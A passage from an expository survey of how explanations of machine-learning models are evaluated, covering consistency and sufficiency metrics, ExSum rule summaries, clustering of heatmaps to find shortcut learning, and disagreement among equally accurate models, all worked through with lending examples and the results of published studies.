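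1. For each image, average DINOv2's descriptions of all the pixels, giving more weight to the pixels that activate the concept. The result, E, describes what the concept responded to.
2. Compare the descriptions from every pair of images by cosine similarity, and add up the similarities, giving more weight to images where the concept is more active.
3. Average the results over all concepts and subtract the result for a "concept" with a random heat map on every image.

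For concept k, with S for each image's share of the total activation, the second step is:

Consistency of k = sum over I ≠ J of S(I) × S(J) × cos(E(I), E(J))

The third step, which has no equivalent in ESS, matters because some rival methods find separate concepts for each class. Two random patches from photographs of school buses are already fairly similar, so these methods would have an unfair advantage without the correction. Suppose a school-bus concept scores 0.7 where random patches score 0.4, while a shared concept scores 0.5 where random patches score 0.1. After subtracting the random scores, the shared concept scores higher, at 0.4 compared with 0.3.

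The formula penalises rare concepts. If a concept is equally active on n images and absent from the rest, its consistency can't exceed 1 − 1/n, because the sum excludes each image's comparison with itself. A concept that picks out the same object in only two photographs can therefore score at most 0.5.

*FaCT*'s concepts had a C²-score of 0.37, while the individual channels of a similar network scored 0.09. In a study, 38 volunteers also found the concepts much easier to interpret than the channels. However, the C²-score depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity, so a pattern that the classifier uses consistently but DINOv2 doesn't represent would score badly. The score may therefore measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues establish faithfulness in other ways, such as deleting concepts and recording how far the class score falls.

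Similar explanations for different classes can be correct. In one of their examples, the model mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball. Concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both class scores, and only a few concepts contributed to just one. The overlap between the two explanations shows why the model confused the sports.

### The same explanation should mean the same prediction

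Dasgupta and colleagues define explanation-to-prediction consistency as the reverse requirement, that inputs with the same explanation should get the same prediction. Ana and Ben can't violate it, because their explanations differ.

If f(x) is the prediction for input x and e(x) is its explanation, the consistency at x is:

Consistency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)

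Here x′ is another input, drawn at random from those the model receives in practice. The explainer's consistency is the average over all x.

Suppose an explainer outputs only the most influential factor, and that factor is credit history for ten applicants. The lender refuses eight of them and approves two. The consistency is 0.8 for each refused applicant and 0.2 for each approved one, so the average consistency is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.68.

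This number is also the success rate of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the prediction at random, in proportion to how often each prediction occurs with that explanation. If 80% of those predictions are "refused" and 20% are "approved", the guess is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Dasgupta and colleagues call this guesser the Gibbs decoder and prove that its error rate is never lower than the best guesser's and never more than twice as high. Here the best guesser always says "refused" and is wrong 20% of the time, while the Gibbs decoder is wrong 32% of the time.

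SHAP always has a consistency of 1, because you can work out the model's output from the SHAP values. A gradient alone isn't enough to do this. For Ana's lender, the gradient is (2, −3, 5) for every applicant, approved or refused.

LIME can fail too. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 if its two features have the same sign. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different predictions, but LIME gives both the same explanation, assigning an importance of 0.44 to the second feature and none to the first. LIME fits a straight-line rule to similar sets of points in both cases, and no such rule can capture whether two signs match.

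Some useless explainers do well on one requirement and badly on the other. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, the scores would be:

| What the explainer returns | Similarity within a class | Explanation-to-prediction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The same three numbers for everybody | 1 | 0.5 |
| A different code for each applicant | 0 | 1 |
| Just the decision, "refused" or "approved" | 1 | 1 |
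| Exact SHAP values | 0.19 for Ana and Ben | 1 |

An explainer that just repeats the model's decision fully meets both requirements without explaining anything, so meeting them is not enough to show that an explanation gives the model's real reasons.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies the converse requirement across models. If two similarly accurate models, trained on different parts of the data, make different predictions for the same image, their explanations should differ, because an identical explanation would have to account for two contradictory predictions.

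### Two meanings of "sufficiency"

Dasgupta and colleagues pair consistency with a stricter requirement they call sufficiency. If the explanation for one input cites a property, every other input with that property should get the same prediction, even if its own explanation cites something else.

The decision-tree lender shows how consistency and sufficiency differ. Suppose ten applicants owe more than $25,000. Five are 30 or over, so the lender refuses them, and the explainer gives the reason "owes more than $25,000". The other five are under 30. The lender approves four of them because they earn enough, and refuses the fifth with the reason "earns less than $40,000". Everyone given the debt explanation was refused, so its consistency is 1. But only six of the ten applicants were refused, so its sufficiency is 0.6. Changing the explanation to "is 30 or over and owes more than $25,000" raises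 the sufficiency to 1.

Sufficiency requires that people can tell whether an explanation applies to a given input without knowing the model's prediction. This requirement rules out an explainer that just repeats the decision. It also makes sufficiency hard to define for SHAP or LIME, because it is unclear when one applicant's list of numbers applies to another. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess these two methods only for consistency.

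The deletion test called sufficiency differs from the sufficiency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues. The deletion test needs only one review, from which it makes an artificial input by removing words. It favoured "dull" as an explanation of "dull, clumsy film" because that word alone kept the model's score almost unchanged. The measure of Dasgupta and colleagues uses many real, unaltered reviews that contain "dull". If many of them say "never dull" and the model rates those as positive, the explanation "contains the word dull" has low sufficiency.

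### When explanations never repeat

A tester can estimate consistency from a sample by checking, for each input, what fraction of the other inputs with the same explanation also have the same prediction. This fails if no other input has the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues count such cases as 0, to be cautious. An explainer that highlighted every word of a film review therefore got an estimate of 0, although its true consistency is 1.

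They prove that no better estimation method can solve this in general. With an unlimited supply of applicants, one explainer could give each applicant a unique code, for a consistency of 1, while another could give each code to two people, one approved and one refused, for a consistency of 0.5. A finite sample will practically never contain both people with the same code, so the two explainers look identical however many applicants the tester examines.

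Consistency is easier to estimate when there are fewer possible explanations. When a decision tree serves as both the model and the explainer, each leaf is one explanation, and the true consistency is 1. A small sample gave an estimate close to 1 for a tree with 64 leaves, but for a tree with 2,048 leaves, it took 4,300 records to reach even 0.9.

SHAP values rarely repeat exactly, so Dasgupta and colleagues tried simplifying them before comparing them. The estimated consistency on four of their six data sets was:

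| Data set | Exact values | One decimal place | Signs of the five largest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Chess | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The low scores in the first column come entirely from too few repeats, since the true value is 1. The other columns are harder to interpret because simplifying the values also removes the guarantee. Suppose one applicant to Ana's lender has SHAP values of −8, −9 and −20, and another has −12, −12 and −20. The first scores 553 and gets the loan, while the second scores 546 and doesn't. Rounded to the nearest ten, both explanations are (−10, −10, −20). A middling estimate can therefore mean that the simplified explanations are inconsistent, that too few of them repeat, or both.

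Consistency and sufficiency also depend on which inputs the model meets. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal classifier can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They showed this effect by dividing the Adult records into two populations with different proportions of high earners, while keeping the model and the explainers the same. In one population, the most consistent explainer was Anchors, which explains a prediction by a rule such as "no capital gains and no education beyond high school". Its consistency was 0.93. In the other, it was SHAP with rounded values, at 0.89. A lender that starts serving a different group of customers would have to measure consistency again, even if its model stayed the same.

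## When do explanations of single cases support a claim about the whole model?

People who read explanations of single cases usually want to learn about the model as a whole. For example, a developer might look at explanations for a handful of film reviews, find that the influential words are sensible, and conclude that the model judges reviews sensibly. Developers measure accuracy by counting a model's successes over a large test set rather than a handful of cases, because a model that guessed between two classes would still get any one review right half the time. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah designed *ExSum*, short for "explanation summary", to do the same kind of counting for explanations.

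### From an impression to a rule

The main example is a RoBERTa model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 95.6% accuracy. In one positive review, "memorable" has a SHAP value of 0.48 and "for" has −0.02, with values scaled so that the largest magnitude in the test set is 1. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words generally count heavily towards a positive classification and that filler words hardly count.

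An ExSum rule states which words it covers and what range their attributions should fall in. Here it covers every word that the data set rates as more positive than "memorable", such as "flawless" and "charming", and the range is 0.48 to 1. Three numbers describe how good the rule is:

Coverage = share of all words that the rule covers

Validity = share of the covered words whose attributions fall in the range

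Sharpness = 1 − probability that a randomly chosen word's attribution falls in the range

Sharpness is needed because a range of −1 to 1 would always be valid and would tell the reader nothing.

| Range for very positive words | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The first rule is almost always wrong. It reflects a real tendency, since only 0.2% of all words have attributions that high, but "memorable" was an extreme case. Widening the range makes the rule valid but nearly uninformative, because 71.4% of all words would satisfy it. The impression about filler words is also unreliable, since only 64% of stop words (such as "the" and "of") have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05.

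### Reading 1, 10 or 30 explanations

The researchers then simulated readers who form general rules after seeing 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. Some start by expecting positive words to have above-average attributions and stop words to stay between −0.05 and 0.05, then adjust these expectations to what they see. Others start with no expectations and use the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the values they have seen. The most cautious make a separate rule for each word, with a margin of 0.03 on either side.

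The table gives the validity of these rules on 1,910 other sentences, averaged over five random selections. The figure in brackets is the validity expected by chance, which is 100% minus the sharpness.

| Rule | 1 explanation | 10 explanations | 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, adjusted expectation | 63% (43%) | 71% (48%) | 66% (44%) |
| Stop words, adjusted expectation | 58% (47%) | 56% (44%) | 57% (45%) |
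| Positive words, range seen | 45% (44%) | 75% (68%) | 82% (74%) |
| Stop words, range seen | 73% (67%) | 84% (75%) | 86% (76%) |
| Separate range for each word seen | 41% (32%) | 68% (52%) | 78% (61%) |

With one explanation, the range seen for positive words does no better than chance, and its validity has a standard deviation of 32 points across selections. Reading more explanations helps, but much of the improvement comes from the ranges getting wider. After 30 explanations, the word-by-word rules beat chance by 17 points, but there are more than 500 rules, and they cover only half of the words in new sentences.

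*ExSum* describes the readers' expectations as "quite incorrect". That seems harsh for the expectation about positive words, which beats chance by at least 20 points at every stage, more than any other rule in the table. A reader with this expectation has learned something about the model, but would still be wrong on about a third of the words.

### A summary in nine rules

With 300 explained sentences and about three hours' work, the researchers wrote nine rules that together cover every word. These are four of them:

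| Words | Coverage | Range | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | 1.2% | −1 to 0.002 | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | −1 to −0.06 | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Stop words | 47.5% | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | −0.11 to 1 | 91.2% | 11.3% |

On new sentences, the nine rules had a validity of 89.4%, against about 75% by chance. A similar summary of a model that detects paraphrased questions had eleven rules and a validity of 90.0%, against 71% by chance. So even careful work on hundreds of explanations gave only a rough picture of either model. Part of the difficulty is that a word's effect depends on its context. For example, in "They felt like the same movie to me", the nearly neutral word "same" has a SHAP value of −0.82.

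The rules unexpectedly showed that the attributions of stop words lean towards positive, apparently because SHAP's masking of these words makes sentences ungrammatical, and the model rates ungrammatical sentences as more negative. It is debatable whether this shows how the model treats normal reviews or only how it reacts to masking.

ExSum tests whether a reader can predict the attributions, not whether the attributions are faithful. If an explainer gave every word a value of 0, a single rule would have perfect coverage, validity and sharpness under ExSum's definitions. The researchers accept that such explanations would be easy to understand and completely wrong, so an ExSum summary needs a separate test of faithfulness.

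### Choosing which cases to read

Few people will spend three hours writing rules, so it matters which explanations they read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, proposed a way to choose them called submodular pick:

1. Explain every input and record the absolute weight of each word in each explanation.
2. Give each word an importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all inputs.
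3. Pick the input whose explanation contains the greatest total importance.
4. Keep picking the input that adds the most importance from words not yet shown, until the reader's time runs out.

Suppose three explanations contain the words "dull, plot", "dull, plot, clumsy" and "great" respectively, and every weight is 1. "Dull" and "plot" have an importance of 1.41 each, and "clumsy" and "great" have 1 each. The procedure picks the second explanation first because its total, 3.83, is the highest. It then picks the third, because the first would add no new words. Picking one explanation at a time this way always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

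Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with crowd workers who had to choose between two classifiers of texts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier had an accuracy of 94.0% on its test set but 57.3% on web pages from outside the dataset, because it relied on features peculiar to its training data. The other had an accuracy of 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the web pages. Each worker saw explanations for six documents. Workers identified the classifier that did better on the web pages more often when submodular pick had chosen the documents than when they were chosen at random.

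In *ExSum*, however, submodular pick generally led to less valid rules than random selection. After ten explanations, the range seen for stop words had a validity of 72% with submodular pick, compared with 84% with random selection, because submodular pick under-represents common words. The two results are compatible because a varied selection is good for spotting a flaw, but a random one is better for estimating how often something happens.

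### What averages cancel or hide

Averaging uses every case and gives one number per feature, but that number depends on whether the average keeps the signs of the attributions. If a feature has an attribution of +0.4 in half the cases and −0.4 in the other half, the plain average is 0, as if the feature had no effect, while the average absolute value is 0.4. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) lets the user choose between signed and absolute sums. Its inputs are time series, so signed values can cancel even within one case, when a measurement counts toward a failure prediction at one moment and against it at the next.

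Absolute values solve this problem but lose other information:

| Attributions of the feature | Average | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 in every case | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +0.4 in half the cases, −0.4 in the rest | 0 | 0.4 |
| +4 in one case in ten, 0 in the rest | 0.4 | 0.4 |

*φ-Table* (2025) similarly criticizes the usual SHAP rankings, which sort features by attribution size without giving direction, uncertainty or stability. A plot of all the attributions would distinguish the three rows immediately.

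Even a feature with an average absolute SHAP value of exactly 0 can affect the model's output. Scientists often discard features with low averages, and *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be a mistake. SHAP replaces some of an input's values with values from other inputs, which can create combinations that never occur in the data. The model's outputs for these combinations can hide the feature's effect on real inputs.

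Their example is a function on a ring, but a smaller one works too. Suppose a lender has four equally common types of applicant, each unusual in either income or debt but never in both. The model gives these scores, with an asterisk where no such applicants exist:

| | Low debt | Average debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | −3* | 1 | −3* |
| Average income | 0 | 0* | 0 |
| Low income | 3* | −1 | 3* |

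The average score is 0. For an applicant with high income and average debt, the SHAP value for income is the average of its contributions in two orders. If income enters first, debt still varies, so the expected score is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1, and income gets −1. If debt enters first, income raises the score from 0 to 1 and gets +1. The SHAP value is therefore 0, as it is for the other three types. Yet among applicants with average debt, those with high income score 1 and those with low income score −1.

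To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The missing combinations then appear among the explained cases, and the average absolute value for income rises to 0.5. They prove that a feature with a low average on the shuffled data is safe to discard. Both examples are contrived, so they don't show how often trained models behave this way.

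A different problem is that averaging heatmaps can hide the features a network uses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average heatmap shows only that the centre of the picture matters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) avoids this by averaging over meaningful segments of the images instead of pixel positions. Heartbeats are easier to combine because they share a time axis. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) plots how often each attribution value occurs at each moment of the beat, which preserves the variation that an average would lose.

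### Clustering heatmaps to find shortcuts

Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted heatmaps into groups to look for Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. One of their classifiers recognised horses well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Some of its heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the horse prediction, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

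It would be easy to miss such a shortcut by looking at a few heatmaps. Someone who checked three random horse pictures would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no tag. If a shortcut appeared in only 2% of pictures, the chance of missing it in 30 would be 55%. Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, therefore uses all the heatmaps:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture in the class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network so that the pixels' shares add up to it.
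2. Shrink the heatmaps and measure how similar each one is to its nearest neighbours.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which looks for sets of heatmaps that are closely linked to each other and weakly linked to the rest.
4. Have a person inspect each group and judge whether it reflects a sound strategy.

For horses, this produced four groups: a horse and rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding equipment. An average similarity score for the class would have shown that the explanations varied, but not that two of the groups depended on the tag.

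The method also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the same method to brain scans and averages the heatmaps within each group, which avoids blending different strategies.

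Clustering is less reliable when few images go against the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested clustering on nine versions of five data sets. Eight versions had only 1,000 images each, and the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images in four of these and in about 74% in the other four. In one version with a 98% match, nearly every image with a bold watermark showed a smiling face. The model trained on it was 94% accurate on validation images with the same bias, but only 51% accurate when bold and faint watermarks were equally common in both classes.

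Delzer and Bender wanted to use the clusters to label the images that contained the shortcut feature. They got no usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both in which the shortcut was a person's gender. Some of the others took so much tuning that the researchers doubt whether someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found it.

Wrong labels can also make a model less accurate. On pictures of ovarian follicles, one method for removing the shortcut raised average accuracy across four groups of images from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true labels. When it used labels from the clusters, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.8%.

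### Do explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Most demonstrations start with a shortcut that the researchers planted or already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help an engineer who didn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of each data set. They classified a model as relying on the shortcut if adding the planted signal moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

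When the tag was present, the shortcut models' heatmaps scored 0.47 to 0.88 for visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means the images are identical. So these explainers can confirm a suspicion about a visible shortcut, but they did much worse with the blur.

However, the heatmaps also produced false positives. For the dog photographs, plain gradients had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map when the model relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it didn't. A conspicuous object can receive attribution even if it has no effect on the class. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks, likewise finds that explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than on how informative it is for the task.

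Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on hand X-rays without a tag. The similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three explainers and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that such heatmaps wouldn't alert an engineer to the problem. Yet by their rule of thumb, a similarity below 0.4 is weak, so the heatmaps from three of the four explainers differed. To interpret that difference, we would need to know how similar the heatmaps of two separately trained normal models are.

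Their study of 200 people is more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some had received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | No warning, normal model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, normal model | Warning, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
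| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less keen on the shortcut model but didn't lead them to reject it. Even with a warning, only those who saw the importance of concepts rejected it. Measuring the importance of concepts requires a person to specify them first, so it can't find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

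Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the information even if people can't see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained a separate classifier to tell from one explanation which kind of model produced it, and tested this classifier on models left out of its training. On simple computer-generated shapes, it was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. For heatmaps of images that belonged to the affected class but lacked the planted signal, it was right for 84% to 90%.

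Using many models of each kind supplies the comparison that the earlier study lacked. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of the shortcut it had to detect, and an engineer who didn't suspect the shortcut wouldn't have those examples. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the field needs new methods to use this information.

### Newer attempts to find shortcuts

Studies disagree about whether explanations can reveal a shortcut when the image being explained lacks it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network to recognise sheep by a planted patch. When the network misclassified a sheep without the patch, the popular explainer Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, which gave no clue to the cause. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports the opposite for a white square in the top left corner of car pictures. Even on images without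 the square, the Grad-CAM map peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and a gradient map 56%. The textbook adds that this helps only "if you know to check".

Several newer methods pool explanations or patterns across a whole data set, so nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds, and the models learned to rely on four of them. The method clearly named three of those four but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without a shortcut. These results are encouraging, but four shortcuts are a small test.

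*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that a vision model relies on to predict a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. It finds graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which earlier work had already identified. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose suspicious patterns and write each one as a true-or-false test that a computer can run on every input. These tests are worded precisely, like ExSum rules, so researchers can count how often each pattern occurs.

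Readers of the explanations also have to notice a shortcut, and the way the explanations are presented can make this harder. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants reviewed eight bar exam candidates with the help of a biased model, and the "junk" in its explanations led them to give the model support it didn't deserve. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that showing the size and direction of each feature's effect improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations. This presentation also made people see slightly more bias and trust the model slightly less.

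*Sparks of Explainability* most directly tests whether people can generalize from explanations of single cases to the whole model. People study explained examples and then predict the model's decisions on other images. Their predictions were less accurate with uninformative explanations than with no explanations.

### What one case can do

A single explanation can still be very useful because researchers can use it to decide what to check across the data. Ribeiro and colleagues looked at one explanation from their classifier of texts about Christianity and atheism and found that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. They then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts and that 99% of those were about atheism, which showed that the problem was widespread.

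They also showed ten images to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but detected snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This task was easier than the one Adebayo and colleagues set, because the ten images included a mistake caused by snow and nearly half of the students had already mentioned snow before seeing explanations.

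One case can also refute a general claim. A lender's claim that its model never takes gender into account is false if even one applicant's score changes when only the recorded gender is changed. An attribution for gender would be weaker evidence because the explainer might be wrong, so it is better to change the input and rerun the model. If the lender claims only that gender rarely matters, one such applicant doesn't refute the claim. *ExSum* calls single observations of this kind "fundamentally exploratory" and requires a population of cases for any claim about fairness.

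But one applicant whose score stays the same when the recorded gender is changed isn't evidence enough that gender never matters. A larger random sample can put an upper limit on how often it does. If the score stays the same for all 300 applicants sampled, we can be 95% confident that changing the recorded gender would affect the scores of fewer than 1% of applicants from the same population. With only 30 applicants, the limit would be about 10%.

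## Do models that predict alike have the same explanations?

A conclusion about one model may not hold for its successor. If a lender retrains its model, the new one can be just as accurate and refuse nearly the same applicants, but for different reasons. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss (its average error) is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

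Rashomon set = {f : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε}

Researchers adapt the definition to their purpose, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes. Some measure the loss on the training data, and others measure it on data the models haven't seen.

### Two warning signs that always occur together

Suppose a lender's records have two yes-or-no columns, one for missed payments and one for calls from a debt collector. Half of the applicants have both warning signs and later default. The other half have neither and repay. Three models score applicants from 0 (approve) to 1 (refuse), and an applicant with both signs gets these SHAP values:

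| Model | Rule | Missed payments | Debt collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uses missed payments only | +0.5 | 0 |
| B | Uses the debt collector only | 0 | +0.5 |
| C | Averages the two | +0.25 | +0.25 |

All three models predict perfectly, and all three explanations are correct. Yet the cosine similarity between A's explanation and B's is 0. The models would give different scores only to an applicant with one sign and not the other, and the records contain no such applicant. For example, someone who had missed payments but never heard from a collector would score 1 with A, 0 with B and 0.5 with C.

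*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set". It cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave attributions of opposite sign to the same features. How much this matters depends on the reader. A refusal notice has to describe the model the lender used, even if the choice was arbitrary. Someone who wants to know what causes people to default shouldn't rely on A's explanation alone.

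### How often do the explanations differ?

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Agreement was strong between models of the same type and much weaker between models of different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. In one example, both models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one.

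Part of the reason is that a linear model's SHAP value for one feature can't depend on the other features, whereas a tree can represent joint effects, such as education counting for more when combined with experience. Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the difference between types persists however much data there is, provided the true pattern contains a joint effect. One step of the proof assumes that if two tree-based models make matching predictions, their SHAP values will also match as the data grow. Models A and B are a counter-example, because each is a tree with a single split and they agree on every record, but they always rank the two features in opposite orders. More data constrain a model's output only for the kinds of input that occur, and SHAP also uses combinations that don't. The survey of 24 data sets is still evidence that the type of model matters, but explanations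 can also differ between models of the same type.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, looked for the causes of disagreement within one type of model, neural networks. They trained the networks in pools of 100. In each pool they varied one random ingredient of training (the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random units) and held the others fixed. They compared attributions from four explainers wherever two networks predicted the same class.

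On three tabular data sets, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the networks' top features. On two image collections, the overlap depended less on which of the three ingredients varied. Varying the starting weights also often left fewer networks with near-optimal accuracy, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. So a large Rashomon set doesn't necessarily mean widely varied predictions or explanations.

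### Agreement as a sign of quality

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, argue that agreement between models is desirable. If adding or removing one training image changes the explanation of that image, they reason, the explanation reflects something peculiar to the image and not a general strategy. Their test works as follows:

1. Split the data into five parts and train five models, each without one of the parts.
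2. Explain every image under all five models.
3. For each image, measure the distance between the explanation from the model that never saw it and the explanation from each of the other four.
4. If both models classified the image correctly, put the distance in a set called S=. If only one did, put it in S≠. If both were wrong, discard it.

One model must not have been trained on the image, because if both had memorised it, that might make their explanations similar. Comparing only explanations of the same image also avoids having to match objects that appear in different places.

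Mean generalizability (MeGe) is high when models that are both right have similar explanations:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S=)

Relative consistency (ReCo) is high when a cut-off γ separates the small distances in S= from the large ones in S≠:

ReCo = max over γ of [TPR(γ) + TNR(γ) − 1]

TPR(γ) is the share of distances up to γ that belong to S=, and TNR(γ) is the share of distances above γ that belong to S≠. ReCo is therefore higher when contradictory predictions have different explanations, as *Sparks of Explainability* requires.

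Suppose S= contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and S≠ contains 0.5 and 0.9. The average distance in S= is 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3 = 0.77. The best cut-off is 0.6. Four of the five distances up to 0.6 belong to S=, and the only one above it belongs to S≠, so ReCo is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8.

Fel and colleagues tested seven explainers and a random control on 50 ImageNet classes, CIFAR-10, satellite images and pictures of clothing. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produce coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the network's output. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where higher is always better. The last column comes from 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change faster than their input.

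| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation | MeGe | ReCo | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradients | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

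On ImageNet, RISE scored 0.66 for MeGe and 0.59 for ReCo, while SmoothGrad scored 0.36 and 0.02.

To check the measures, Fel and colleagues damaged the models by adding noise to up to 30% of the layers or by training with up to 30% wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, but faithfulness correlation on ImageNet hardly changed. That makes sense, since an explanation can describe a bad model accurately. The drop in MeGe and ReCo means that they partly measure the model's quality. The researchers regard this as an advantage because they also want to find models that are easier to explain.

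The scores need some caution. The stated distance is one minus the absolute rank correlation, which lies between 0 and 1, so MeGe should never be below 0.5. Several reported scores are below 0.5, so the calculation must have differed from the description. The absolute value is also an odd choice, because it treats completely reversed rankings as identical. Models A and B rank the two warning signs in opposite orders, so their correlation is −1 and their distance would be 0.

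The printed formula for ReCo depends on how often the models are right, although ReCo was meant to be independent of accuracy. In the worked example, if every distance in S= occurred ten times instead of once, ReCo would rise from 0.80 to 0.98 even though the explanations had not changed. The usual definitions of TPR and TNR, which divide by the sizes of S= and S≠, would give 0.75 in both cases. The researchers may have used those definitions in practice.

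A high MeGe can also come from the explainer. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input multiply gradients by the pixel values, which are the same for every model, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the methods' scores. An edge detector would get a perfect MeGe because its maps don't depend on the model, but it would get a poor ReCo because the maps would be just as similar when the models' predictions differed.

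But ReCo can penalise correct explanations. Suppose one lender refuses anyone who owes more than $25,000 and another refuses anyone who owes more than $30,000. They disagree about an applicant who owes $27,000, yet debt is the right explanation for both decisions.

### The case for letting explanations differ

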